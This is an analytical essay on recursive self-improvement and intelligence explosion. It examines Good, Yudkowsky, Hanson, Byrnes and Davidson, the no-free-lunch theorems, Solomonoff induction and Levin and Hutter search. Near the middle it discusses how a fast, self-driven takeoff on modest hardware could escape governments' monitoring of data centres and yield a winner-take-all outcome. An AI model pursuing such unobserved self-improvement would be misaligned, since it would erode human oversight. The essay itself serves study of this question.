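# Could an AI find an efficient general-purpose algorithm by improving itself, with little feedback from the world?

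## The claim and the objection

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making further improvements. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence, and it is central to most accounts of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in machine ability that leaves human ability far behind. Some of those accounts also assume that an AI could improve itself mostly by thinking and computing, with few experiments in the outside world, until it had one efficient algorithm that worked in every domain. A standing objection is that building a better problem-solver is usually far harder than solving the problems it is meant to solve. If so, a system too weak to solve those problems would also be too weak to improve itself.

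### A chess program and the rule that trained it

The object level is the problem somebody wants solved, which for a chess program is winning games. The program contains a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn a board position into a score for each possible move. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the resulting network is the trained model.

A learning algorithm set those weights. It is the rule by which the system changes in response to data. A simple one has the program play a game, notes who won, nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the program's predictions more accurate, and repeats this a few million times. The rule may fit on a page and contain nothing about openings or endgames, because what the program learns about them is stored in the weights.

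Suppose a programmer suspects that another rule would train stronger programs, perhaps one with larger nudges early on. Finding the best rule is a meta-level problem. The direct approach is to write down many candidate rules, train a fresh chess program with each, let the programs play one another, keep the rule whose program wins, and then try variations on it. This is meta-optimisation, a search over optimisers or learning algorithms, each judged by how well it does on object-level problems.

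An optimiser here is any process that finds the few good options in a large space of mostly bad ones. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a car. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that travels, so any process that reliably produces cars has a good deal of optimising power. By this standard, natural selection, an engineer and the learning rule are all optimisers, and so is the chess program itself when it picks one move out of thirty.

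The chess program can get stronger for weeks while its learning rule stays the same. Yudkowsky calls an unchanging layer like this a "protected" meta-level, and he sees most of history as improvement on top of one. Species grew more complex while natural selection worked in much the same way, and the sciences built on one another while the human brain stayed as it was when people invented farming. A few changes did alter the meta-level (his example in biology is sexual reproduction), and each time later improvement was faster. An AI that could redesign how it learns and thinks would have no protected level.

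### From Good to Yudkowsky

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might program a child's mind and then educate it. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts that self-improvement was also among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*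 (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes it.

Good's argument contains no quantities. "Better" could mean one per cent better, and Good doesn't specify how much work each improvement takes or whether the designer has to build and test things along the way. The argument also starts from a machine already far beyond human ability. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions critics who see this as a Catch-22, since the process would need superhuman ability to begin. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one missing quantity by making explicit the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Under that assumption, a chain of slightly better systems leads to a superintelligent one.

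Yudkowsky discussed this question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, during a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. In one post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky explains the recursive step with an example that starts with a request for a chess program. A human programmer would write it using knowledge of chess, general programming skill, and a brain that natural selection built. A sufficiently advanced AI would do much the same, except that human programmers built its mind.

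Then somebody gives the AI another programming job, which is to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The AI's own memory runs on X, so if it finds an improvement, X+1, it can install X+1 in itself. From then on it does every job with a better memory, and one of those jobs may be the search for X+2. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the level that shapes the AI's thinking has "collapsed to identity" with the object level. The chess program cannot improve itself this way, because skill at chess does not help anyone write training rules.

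The example assumes that the AI can find X+1 and recognise it as better, though neither is trivial. Yampolskiy points out that in general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement.

Yudkowsky also thought that some self-improvement loops stall. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can rewrite itself, but he expects a single boost of perhaps 50% and no further gains. Yampolskiy imagines 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon zero. Both sets of figures are illustrations, not measurements. The gains stop because the faster compiler produces the same output sooner but has no new ways to speed programs up. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky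 concluded that self-improvement should "either flatline or FOOM", where "foom" means a leap within weeks or hours to something far smarter than anything else. He argued that anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He gave no derivation of this, and doubted that simple growth equations could describe a self-improving AI.

The term has since come to cover several different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loose usage that would cover almost any technology, and a strict one, from Favaro and Clark, for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes an AI that builds an entirely new AI, and also loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the improving system can be a whole research operation of AI agents, people,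 automated tests and computers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Yudkowsky's older criterion, which requires a gain in the capacity to improve, not only in performance at some task. Yampolskiy's version is that the system "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster kind of memory would meet this criterion, but buying more memory chips would not.

Some people, but not all, would say that a company is engaged in recursive self-improvement if its AI agents help build next year's model. It does not follow that the agents could have done the work by thinking alone, or that the result would be one algorithm good at everything.

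### The claim in four premises

That stronger claim needs four things to be true.

1. An efficient domain-agnostic algorithm exists: one procedure that works across many kinds of problem without redesign for each, at a cost in computation and data that somebody could actually pay.
2. A system can find this algorithm by self-directed search, proposing changes to itself, judging them and keeping the good ones.
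3. The search needs little environmental interaction, meaning feedback that the system could not have got by running its own code on what it already holds.
4. Each gain helps with the next, by enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find.

The premises are largely independent, and people who accept one often reject another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, firmly accepts the first. He argues for a yet-undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human brain as proof that one can exist. On his account, the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, repeated across some hundred million similar units and starting from random settings. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome. Yet the same design, without modification, enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, none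 of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes does not think the sudden leap requires self-improvement, because human researchers might find the algorithm themselves.

Hanson denies the first premise, at least in its dramatic form. He grants that a theory of minds that gave vast efficiency gains all at once might lead to an explosion, but he thinks no such theory exists. He compares a mind to a city, which works well because people got a great many interdependent details right, one at a time. Nobody expects a genius to deduce the perfect city and build it from scratch. The brain is some evidence against him, since one design copes with an enormous range of tasks. But it is poor evidence for the third premise, because a brain needs years of experience in the world to become good at anything, and evolution tested every change to its design on living animals.

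On the second premise, Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that the field's fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one. He distinguished two ways of trying. A system can search all possible programs up to some length for one that is provably better, which is sure to succeed if a better program exists but takes far too much computation to be practical. Or it can engineer a replacement and test it, as a scientist would.

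Current opinion on premise 3 leans against the strong claim. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended improvement. It concludes that theory permits only the bounded kind unless the system gets continued "grounding" or some architectural ingredient that present systems lack. But the survey counts "data, compute, environment" as grounding, and extra computing power is not feedback from the world in the sense of premise 3. A system that needed only more computers could still satisfy the premise. The theorems behind the survey's conclusion also rest on modelling assumptions.

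Yudkowsky appeals to evolution to support the fourth premise. He argues that our ancestors' brains were under roughly constant selection pressure, and that progress shows no sign of having slowed. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. So better brains did not become drastically harder to find on the way to the human level. This evidence matters, but it comes from a single lineage, which we look at because it led to us.

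Hanson offers Douglas Engelbart's work as a counterexample. In the 1960s, Engelbart tried to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and its 1968 demonstration astonished a thousand computer professionals. But the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the brains that designed them. This distinction is fair, but it also means that the case Yudkowsky cares about has no historical precedent to check it against. Growth models can be used to study how fast improvements get harder and whether better improvers can keep up.

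### The objection

Against all this stands an argument with few moving parts.

1. To improve an optimiser is to search among possible optimisers for a better one. That is itself an optimisation problem.
2. It is usually a harder problem than the one the optimiser is for, because a candidate optimiser shows its worth only through its results on object-level problems. To compare two training rules for chess, the programmer has to train two chess programs.
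3. A system that cannot cheaply solve the object-level problem will therefore not cheaply solve the meta-level one.
4. So a system cannot lift itself from weakness to general ability by working on itself. The ability has to come from somewhere else, such as human designers or long contact with the world.

A version of this objection is decades old. According to Hall, critics called the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". He wrote in 2007 that attempts to build one had failed consistently for half a century. Those failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the optimists expected early failures too. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak AI told to improve itself would do nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and that human programmers would have to keep improving an early system until it could take over. Both sides therefore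 expect weak systems to fail, but they disagree about whether the objection stops being true above some level of ability that ordinary engineering can reach.

The objection applies mainly to the second premise and, through it, to the fourth. It is compatible with the first, since an algorithm can exist and still be very hard to find. It depends on the words "usually" in step 2 and "cheaply" in step 3. Defenders can reply that finding a better learning rule takes a lot of effort once, but the rule stays useful, so that effort should be weighed against all the problems it will help solve, not a single game of chess. They can also point to natural selection, a crude process that produced brains capable of designing bridges, as evidence that an optimiser can produce one far more capable than itself. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years, with every candidate living or dying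 in a real environment, so a critic will reply that it did not produce brains "cheaply".

### Why the answer matters

If all four premises hold, machine ability could rise very quickly, because progress would depend on computing speed rather than on the time experiments take. This could happen on modest equipment, with little for outsiders to notice. Byrnes has guessed at the resources involved, although his scenario relies only on the first premise. He thinks the right algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He also thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from today's language models. If his figures are right, tens of thousands of people and groups could build such a system, and governments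 would gain only a little by monitoring every large data centre.

If instead each improvement takes large training runs and many experiments, progress depends on chips, electricity and money, which are hard to hide and which a government can count and perhaps limit. A firm with enough hardware and many AI researchers might still improve its systems very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even when the nearest rival is only a few months behind.

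## What makes an algorithm general: priors, learning rules and the no-free-lunch theorems

Premise 1 is that an efficient domain-agnostic algorithm exists. Defenders of an intelligence explosion usually mean a single algorithm that does well on the problems our world tends to produce. The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, show that no algorithm does well on every conceivable problem, but they don't rule out one that does well on the problems our world produces. People still dispute how much those problems have in common and how an algorithm could come to fit them.

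### Eight functions and two searches

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies a minimal model of search, in which an unknown function assigns a value to each point in a finite set. A search algorithm evaluates one point at a time, using the values it has already found to choose the next point, and never evaluates the same point twice. It has no other information about the function. The model counts only the number of evaluations and ignores computing time.

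Suppose three points, A, B and C, each hold a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from points to values. One search checks the points in the order A, B, C, and another in the order C, A, B.

| Values at A, B, C | Looks to find a 1, order A-B-C | Looks to find a 1, order C-A-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
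| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both searches need 11 looks over the seven functions that contain a 1, an average of about 1.57. If the all-zero function counts as three looks, both averages become 1.75. The other four orders give the same totals. Choosing the next point based on earlier results doesn't help either, because a search that is still looking has seen only 0s. If A holds a 0, for example, four functions remain. Two of them have a 1 at B and two have a 1 at C, so there is no reason to prefer either point.

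Wolpert and Macready's theorem extends this to any finite set of points and values. Across all possible functions, any two algorithms given the same number of looks produce each sequence of observed values equally often. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for both algorithms. If an algorithm beats random search on some functions, it loses by the same total amount on the rest. Averaged over all landscapes, a climber looking for a summit does no better by always walking uphill than by always walking downhill.

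Now suppose that the values never fall from A to B to C. The functions that contain a 1 are then 0-0-1, 0-1-1 and 1-1-1. The order C-A-B always finds a 1 at the first look, while A-B-C needs two looks on average. The two orders no longer tie because some rearrangements of the values can't occur. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, over a set of equally likely functions, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

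Very few sets meet this condition. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets do, and with ten points the fraction is roughly one in 10^305. Quite mild restrictions, such as a limit on how steeply the value can change between neighbouring points, are enough to break it. Igel and Toussaint conclude that nobody should expect the condition to hold in practice. Their result implies that some algorithm is then better than another, but it doesn't identify which.

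### Structure has to be known

Wolpert and Macready argued that the structure of real problems justifies an algorithm only if somebody knows what that structure is and builds it in. The reply they anticipated, that real problems have structure, is therefore not enough to answer the theorem. In the example, a searcher who knows that the values rise from A to C should start at C. A searcher who knows only that the values are in order, either rising or falling, should look at both ends first. That takes 8 looks over the six cases, while starting at one end and working along takes 9. A searcher who knows only that there is some pattern has no reason to prefer one order over another.

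Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes an algorithm's expected performance as the alignment between two lists of numbers. One list describes how the algorithm behaves on each possible problem, and the other gives the probability of meeting each problem. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the expected performance. The algorithm's prior is the set of implicit assumptions it holds, before it sees data, about which problems it will meet.

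Wolpert's best example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst one. Over all possible problems, it does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a case in which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no scientist would use it, but nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes everyone so sure. A self-improving AI that tests its modifications and keeps the best performers relies on the same unwritten assumption. This is little reason to doubt that testing works, but it means that testing depends on a prior.

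### Chollet's essay and a ladder of predictors

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He answered that the theorem concerns a universe in which every function is equally likely, and that our universe is not like that.

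Yudkowsky then compares four ways to predict a sequence of coin tosses. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is unbeatable if the coin has exactly that bias, but it never learns anything. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). On the same coin, it starts at 50% and comes close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and it would have found a bias of 7% just as well. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and never finds the cycle, which a person soon spots. Solomonoff induction is the most general of the four and would find any pattern that a reasonably short program can generate.

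All four obey the no-free-lunch theorem, since none of them can predict pure noise. But each does well in more of the situations our world produces than the one before it, though it makes some extra mistakes at the start. This seems enough to defeat Chollet's use of the theorem, because Premise 1 requires an algorithm near the general end of this range, not one that wins in every mathematically possible universe. The algorithm must also be practical to run, and the most general of the four is not.

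### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the scheme in 1964. It includes every program that outputs a string of bits, and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

Such predictions are usually scored by log loss. If a predictor gave the actual outcome a probability p, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for an outcome at 50% and two bits for an outcome at 25%. Solomonoff's mixture gives any predictor whose program is L bits long a weight of at least 2^−L, so it gives every sequence at least 2^−L times the probability that this predictor gives it. A factor of 2^−L in probability adds L bits of loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most L bits more than the predictor's, however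 long the sequence. A predictor with a thousand-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most a thousand bits in total, even over a billion predictions.

No computer can run this scheme. To check which programs agree with the data, it would have to know what each one outputs, and some programs run forever without outputting anything. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. This is known as the halting problem. A computer could stop every program after a fixed time, but then the guarantee would no longer cover every rival.

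However well designed, no predictor that a computer can run is perfectly general, even in a world that follows computable laws. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) restates an old argument for this. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor gives the higher probability. The predictor is therefore wrong about which bit is likelier at every step, yet a computer can generate the sequence about as fast as it can run the predictor.

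There is also a philosophical difficulty, because what counts as a short program depends on the programming language. With a suitable language, one can present any preference as a preference for simplicity. Wolpert similarly objects that attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorems with Solomonoff's prior assume a prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorems allow. Ebtekar and colleagues largely accept the point. They propose favouring programs that are short for somebody with a given stock of information, such as an AI with a command line, its own code and access to the web. The AI can then use any language it can download. They prove that a rival can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data, and that no program can create such information.

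They ignore running time in their proof and set aside the trade-off between time and data. So Solomonoff's prior makes the idea of a nearly universal learner precise, but it doesn't support premise 1's claim of efficiency.

### Where a good prior could come from

An AI without a good prior might try to learn one from earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to this approach, since learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature's genes fix a function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number from 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11.

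If the original population contained every possible function equally often, the survivors include about 288 quintillion functions that agree on 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer for a new number, so three days of selection have left the population no better than guessing. The survivors do much better if simple functions were more common from the start, as they would be if chemistry assembles simple circuits more readily than complicated ones. Selection can improve a prior only if the prior already fits the world to some extent.

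This is less of a problem for a self-improving AI than it sounds, because any real AI inherits human-written code, mathematics and a great deal of data about the world. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is readily available to any such system. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered it with infinite computation, and they leave open how much of the design is historical accident.

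How well one prior can fit the world's problems is an empirical question, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all randomly chosen data are about as complex as they can be, so nothing can compress them or learn from them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns, and that this is why the same few designs work in so many domains.

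In one experiment, they took tables of data from unrelated fields, including advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network on these images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet the network predicted well on rows it had not seen. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its success. In another experiment, they set the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, at random and used it to generate sequences. The untrained model produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

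These results support the existence of a broad, weak prior that helps almost everywhere, but they don't show that it is a good prior everywhere. The convolutional network learned from tables, but it may not have learned from them as well as a method made for tables would. People had also collected those datasets because they expected to find patterns in them.

### The trained model and the rule that trained it

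Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that learning algorithms transfer very well to new domains, even though trained networks transfer badly. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He is replying to sceptics who see the narrowness of many trained models as evidence against a general algorithm. AlphaZero, for example, can master both chess and Go, although a network it has trained on chess is no good at Go. The transformer was developed for text but also works for images, sound and the control of robots. Like Byrnes, Davidson also points to human learning, which evolved on the savannah but now allows people to do string theory. He concludes that if AIs develop a learning algorithm on one set of tasks, and it "doesn't look highly specialised", we should expect it to work on very different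 tasks.

The distinction is right, and it explains how premise 1 could be true even if every trained model is narrow. But the examples are weaker than they look, because in each case either people or evolution had already done much to make the algorithm general.

AlphaZero's designers built it for two-player games with exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, and chess and Go are both of that type. The transformer's record is more impressive, but it is one success among the many designs that researchers tried over the years, and we hear less about the ones that failed to spread beyond their first use. Researchers also had to adapt it to each new kind of input, for instance by cutting images into patches that it could process as a sequence.

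The transformer also worked on images, but it needed a lot of data to do well. Goldblum and colleagues compared an image transformer with GoogLeNet, an older and smaller convolutional network. The transformer was better on ImageNet, which has over a million images, and significantly worse on two datasets of about 50,000 training images each. This is a difficulty for Davidson's argument, which requires an algorithm that learns new jobs from about as little data as a person does. Goldblum and colleagues combined the strengths of the two networks by training both, blending their outputs, and penalising any departure from the smaller one. So a single learner can cope with both large and small datasets, although here the researchers chose its components.

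Human learning is Davidson's strongest case, because people can learn string theory and evolution can't have selected for that directly. But our ancestors on the savannah already faced varied tasks, including finding food, making tools, judging one another's intentions and coping with changing climates. People also invented writing and mathematics in forms that other people could learn, which makes it less surprising that human brains can handle them.

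None of the three cases involved an automatic search on a narrow set of tasks that found an algorithm which also worked on unrelated tasks. DiscoRL, a learning rule that Google DeepMind found by machine search, comes closer. Davidson proposes that an AI company pursue transfer deliberately, by developing learning algorithms on some digital tasks, testing them on other digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeating until something transfers. He thinks this puts companies in a far stronger position than evolution, in which nothing aimed at transfer or measured it.

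Goldblum and colleagues imagine choosing the best of 100 million image classifiers by testing them all on 20,000 held-back images. With 99% confidence, the winner's test score is within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. This margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. When the candidates are learning algorithms and the goal is transfer between tasks, each test task counts as a single piece of evidence, however many examples it contains. For a million learning algorithms tested on 50 independent tasks, the same kind of bound allows a gap of about 43 percentage points between the winner's test score and its performance on new tasks, which is almost no guarantee. With 20,000 independent tasks, the allowed gap falls to about 2 points.

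These are worst-case figures, and the real gaps could be much smaller. They favour Davidson's plan if AIs can produce tens of thousands of tasks that really differ from one another, as he expects. But the bound covers only new tasks from the same source as the test tasks, so it doesn't cover the step from digital work to, say, repairing boilers. There, Davidson can only hope that the two have enough structure in common, and check this with the few real-world tests he includes.

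### One ability or many

Hanson has a more basic doubt about whether there is a single thing to improve. In *The Betterness Explosion* he imagines somebody who discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including theorising about betterness, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "better" is a word for whatever we want, and there is no reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same kind of word. An intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and making it more intelligent means improving a wide range of them, usually one by one. He allows an exception when something is holding back many abilities at once, as a drug might, because removing it improves them all. Otherwise, he says, very general and useful theories are "quite rare".

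Hanson considers such theories rare but doesn't rule them out. He asks for clearer signs that one exists. The transformer is a partial answer to him, since one change in design was followed by rapid progress in translation, programming, image recognition and much else. But each of those abilities also took suitable data and a great deal of engineering. Hanson could fairly say that intelligence is still a bundle of many abilities, even if one learning algorithm can now acquire most of them.

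Chollet's essay raises a similar doubt without relying on any theorem. He holds that intelligence is situational, and that a mind develops only together with its senses, body and surroundings. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes set in a moving head.

Yudkowsky replies that a learner can have a built-in head start without being rigid. Laplace's rule, set up as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, starts by giving heads a 73% chance. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the estimate drops to about 13% after a thousand tosses and is still falling. A brain may be like that, or it may be like the fixed rule that can never learn, and we need evidence to know which. He also points out that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, where none of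 their ancestors lived. And he objects to the step from "some experience is necessary" to "a great deal of experience is necessary". An AI that needed three days of experience to master an octopus's body would hardly be delayed.

Yudkowsky's logic on this point is better than his evidence. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in three days, but a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Chollet is right that a learner needs experience of its situation, but neither he nor Yudkowsky shows how much it needs in a laboratory or a hospital.

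Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. The AI researcher Shane Legg once collected 71 definitions, and Yudkowsky discusses a few of them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". This covers breadth but ignores the resources used, so an impossible machine running Solomonoff's scheme would score extremely well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does include resources, defining intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals, but a superb chess program would meet his definition. Yudkowsky himself defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", meaning how reliably a system can achieve its goals across many domains, given the resources it uses. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later adopted this definition. By this measure,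 a chess program is too narrow and Solomonoff's scheme needs too many resources, while humans do fairly well on both breadth and efficiency.

This is the most useful definition for premise 1, because it requires both breadth and efficiency. But it doesn't specify which domains count, or how much weight each one gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that this choice is unavoidable, because any claim to general learning assumes a distribution of tasks, even if nobody states it. An AI that can do ten thousand kinds of software work may be more or less general than a person, depending on how much weight software gets.

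## Universal search and the limits set by computational complexity

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published a general method for solving any problem whose answers a computer can check. Unlike Solomonoff's scheme, Levin search can run on a computer. It needs no feedback from the world and is slower than the best program for the problem only by a fixed factor, but that factor is enormous.

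### Levin search

Suppose somebody wants the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Multiplication is the verifier here, a procedure that reliably checks whether an answer is correct.

Levin search runs every possible program at the same time. A program L bits long gets a share 2^−L of the computing time, which is also its weight in Solomonoff's prior. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. The shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is also the beginning of a longer one. The verifier checks each answer a program outputs, and the search stops at the first right one. Programs that run forever don't stop the others from running, because each uses only its own share of the time.

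Suppose a program L bits long would factor the number in time T, including the time to check its answer. It gets 2^−L of the computer's time, so it finishes after 2^L × T, and the search stops by then. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the general bound. For every program p of length l(p), even if nobody knows p in advance, the search takes at most 2^l(p) times as long as running p and checking its answer.

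A 200-bit program is as long as 25 characters of text, and universal search's slowdown factor for it is 2^200, or about 10^60. A computer doing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would have done fewer than 10^36 operations if it had been running since the Big Bang. Most useful programs are much longer than 25 characters, and each extra character multiplies the factor by 256.

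But the slowdown factor doesn't grow with the size of the input. If any program can factor numbers in a time that grows slowly with the number of digits, then Levin search can too. Levin search is simple enough for a student to write in an afternoon, and it is already optimal, up to this constant factor, for factoring, scheduling, finding formal proofs and any other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

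Hutter notes that people have used Levin search successfully when they applied it carefully. One way to make it practical is to choose a programming language in which the useful programs are very short. If the right program takes 20 bits, the slowdown is only a factor of about a million. But the designer of such a language has to know what kind of program the problem needs, and this knowledge is a prior.

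### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter's algorithm, M, avoids this limitation by looking for proofs about programs instead of checking their answers. The user supplies a program p* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps very slowly, or just a formal specification of the problem. M runs three processes in parallel.

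Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in some formal system of logic, starting with the shortest. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same output as p* and never takes longer than the time given by a formula t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.

Process B also gets 10% of the computing time. It evaluates the formulas on the list for the user's input x. It divides its time as Levin search does, so that shorter programs and formulas get more. It records the program with the smallest guaranteed running time so far.

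Process C gets the other 80% and computes the answer. It works in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each round, it picks the program that has the best guarantee at that point and runs it from the beginning. When a program finishes, M prints its answer and stops.

Hutter proves that, for every program p with such a proof,

time of M on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p

Here t_p(x) is the guaranteed running time of p, and time_tp(x) is the time needed to compute that guarantee, which is usually very short. The factor of 5 comes from process C, which may use up to four times as many steps as p needs because it keeps doubling its step allowance and starting again. C gets only 80% of the computer's time, so the factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

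The other two numbers do not depend on the input, but they are huge:

- d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(p) and l(t_p) are the lengths in bits of the program and its time formula. With 200 bits for the program and 50 for the formula, d_p is about 7 × 10^76.
- c_p is about 40 × 2^(l(proof) + 1), multiplied by something proportional to the square of the proof's length. For a proof of 10,000 bits, which is less than a page of text, c_p is more than 10^3000.

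Levin's factor multiplies the running time, whereas M adds a fixed amount of time, c_p, so on large enough inputs M is only about five times slower than the best program. The proofs don't depend on the particular input, so a sensible user would also save the list of programs for next time. This would spread c_p over many uses, but the proof search would take too long for anyone to finish it even once.

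M seems to conflict with a 1967 theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another takes no more than the logarithm of its time on all but a few inputs, and that program can be improved on in the same way, without end. M is itself a program, so on any of these problems some programs must be vastly faster than M.

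Hutter answers that M considers only programs with a proof of correctness. If one of the vastly faster programs had such a proof, M would eventually find it and match the program's speed to within a constant factor, so the program would not be vastly faster. The programs that beat M are therefore correct but cannot be proved correct in M's system of logic. Blum's problems are artificial. Hutter thinks that requiring a proof is often a weak restriction in practice, because people who invent an algorithm for a precise problem usually prove that it works. The Gödel machine, a design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, has a similar restriction.

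### Where the difficulty went

Hutter's example is multiplying two matrices, square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The method taught in school takes about 2n³ steps. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81 steps, times a constant. If the user gives M the school method, M is at most five times slower than Strassen's on large matrices. Hutter added that nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed, but that if one did, M would match it too.

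In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so no n² log n method exists. In 2002, M could already get as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, provided that its system of logic can express the proof of the faster method. This helped no one, because M would first have had to check every shorter string of symbols that might have been a proof. People learned the right exponent only when an AI found it by other means.

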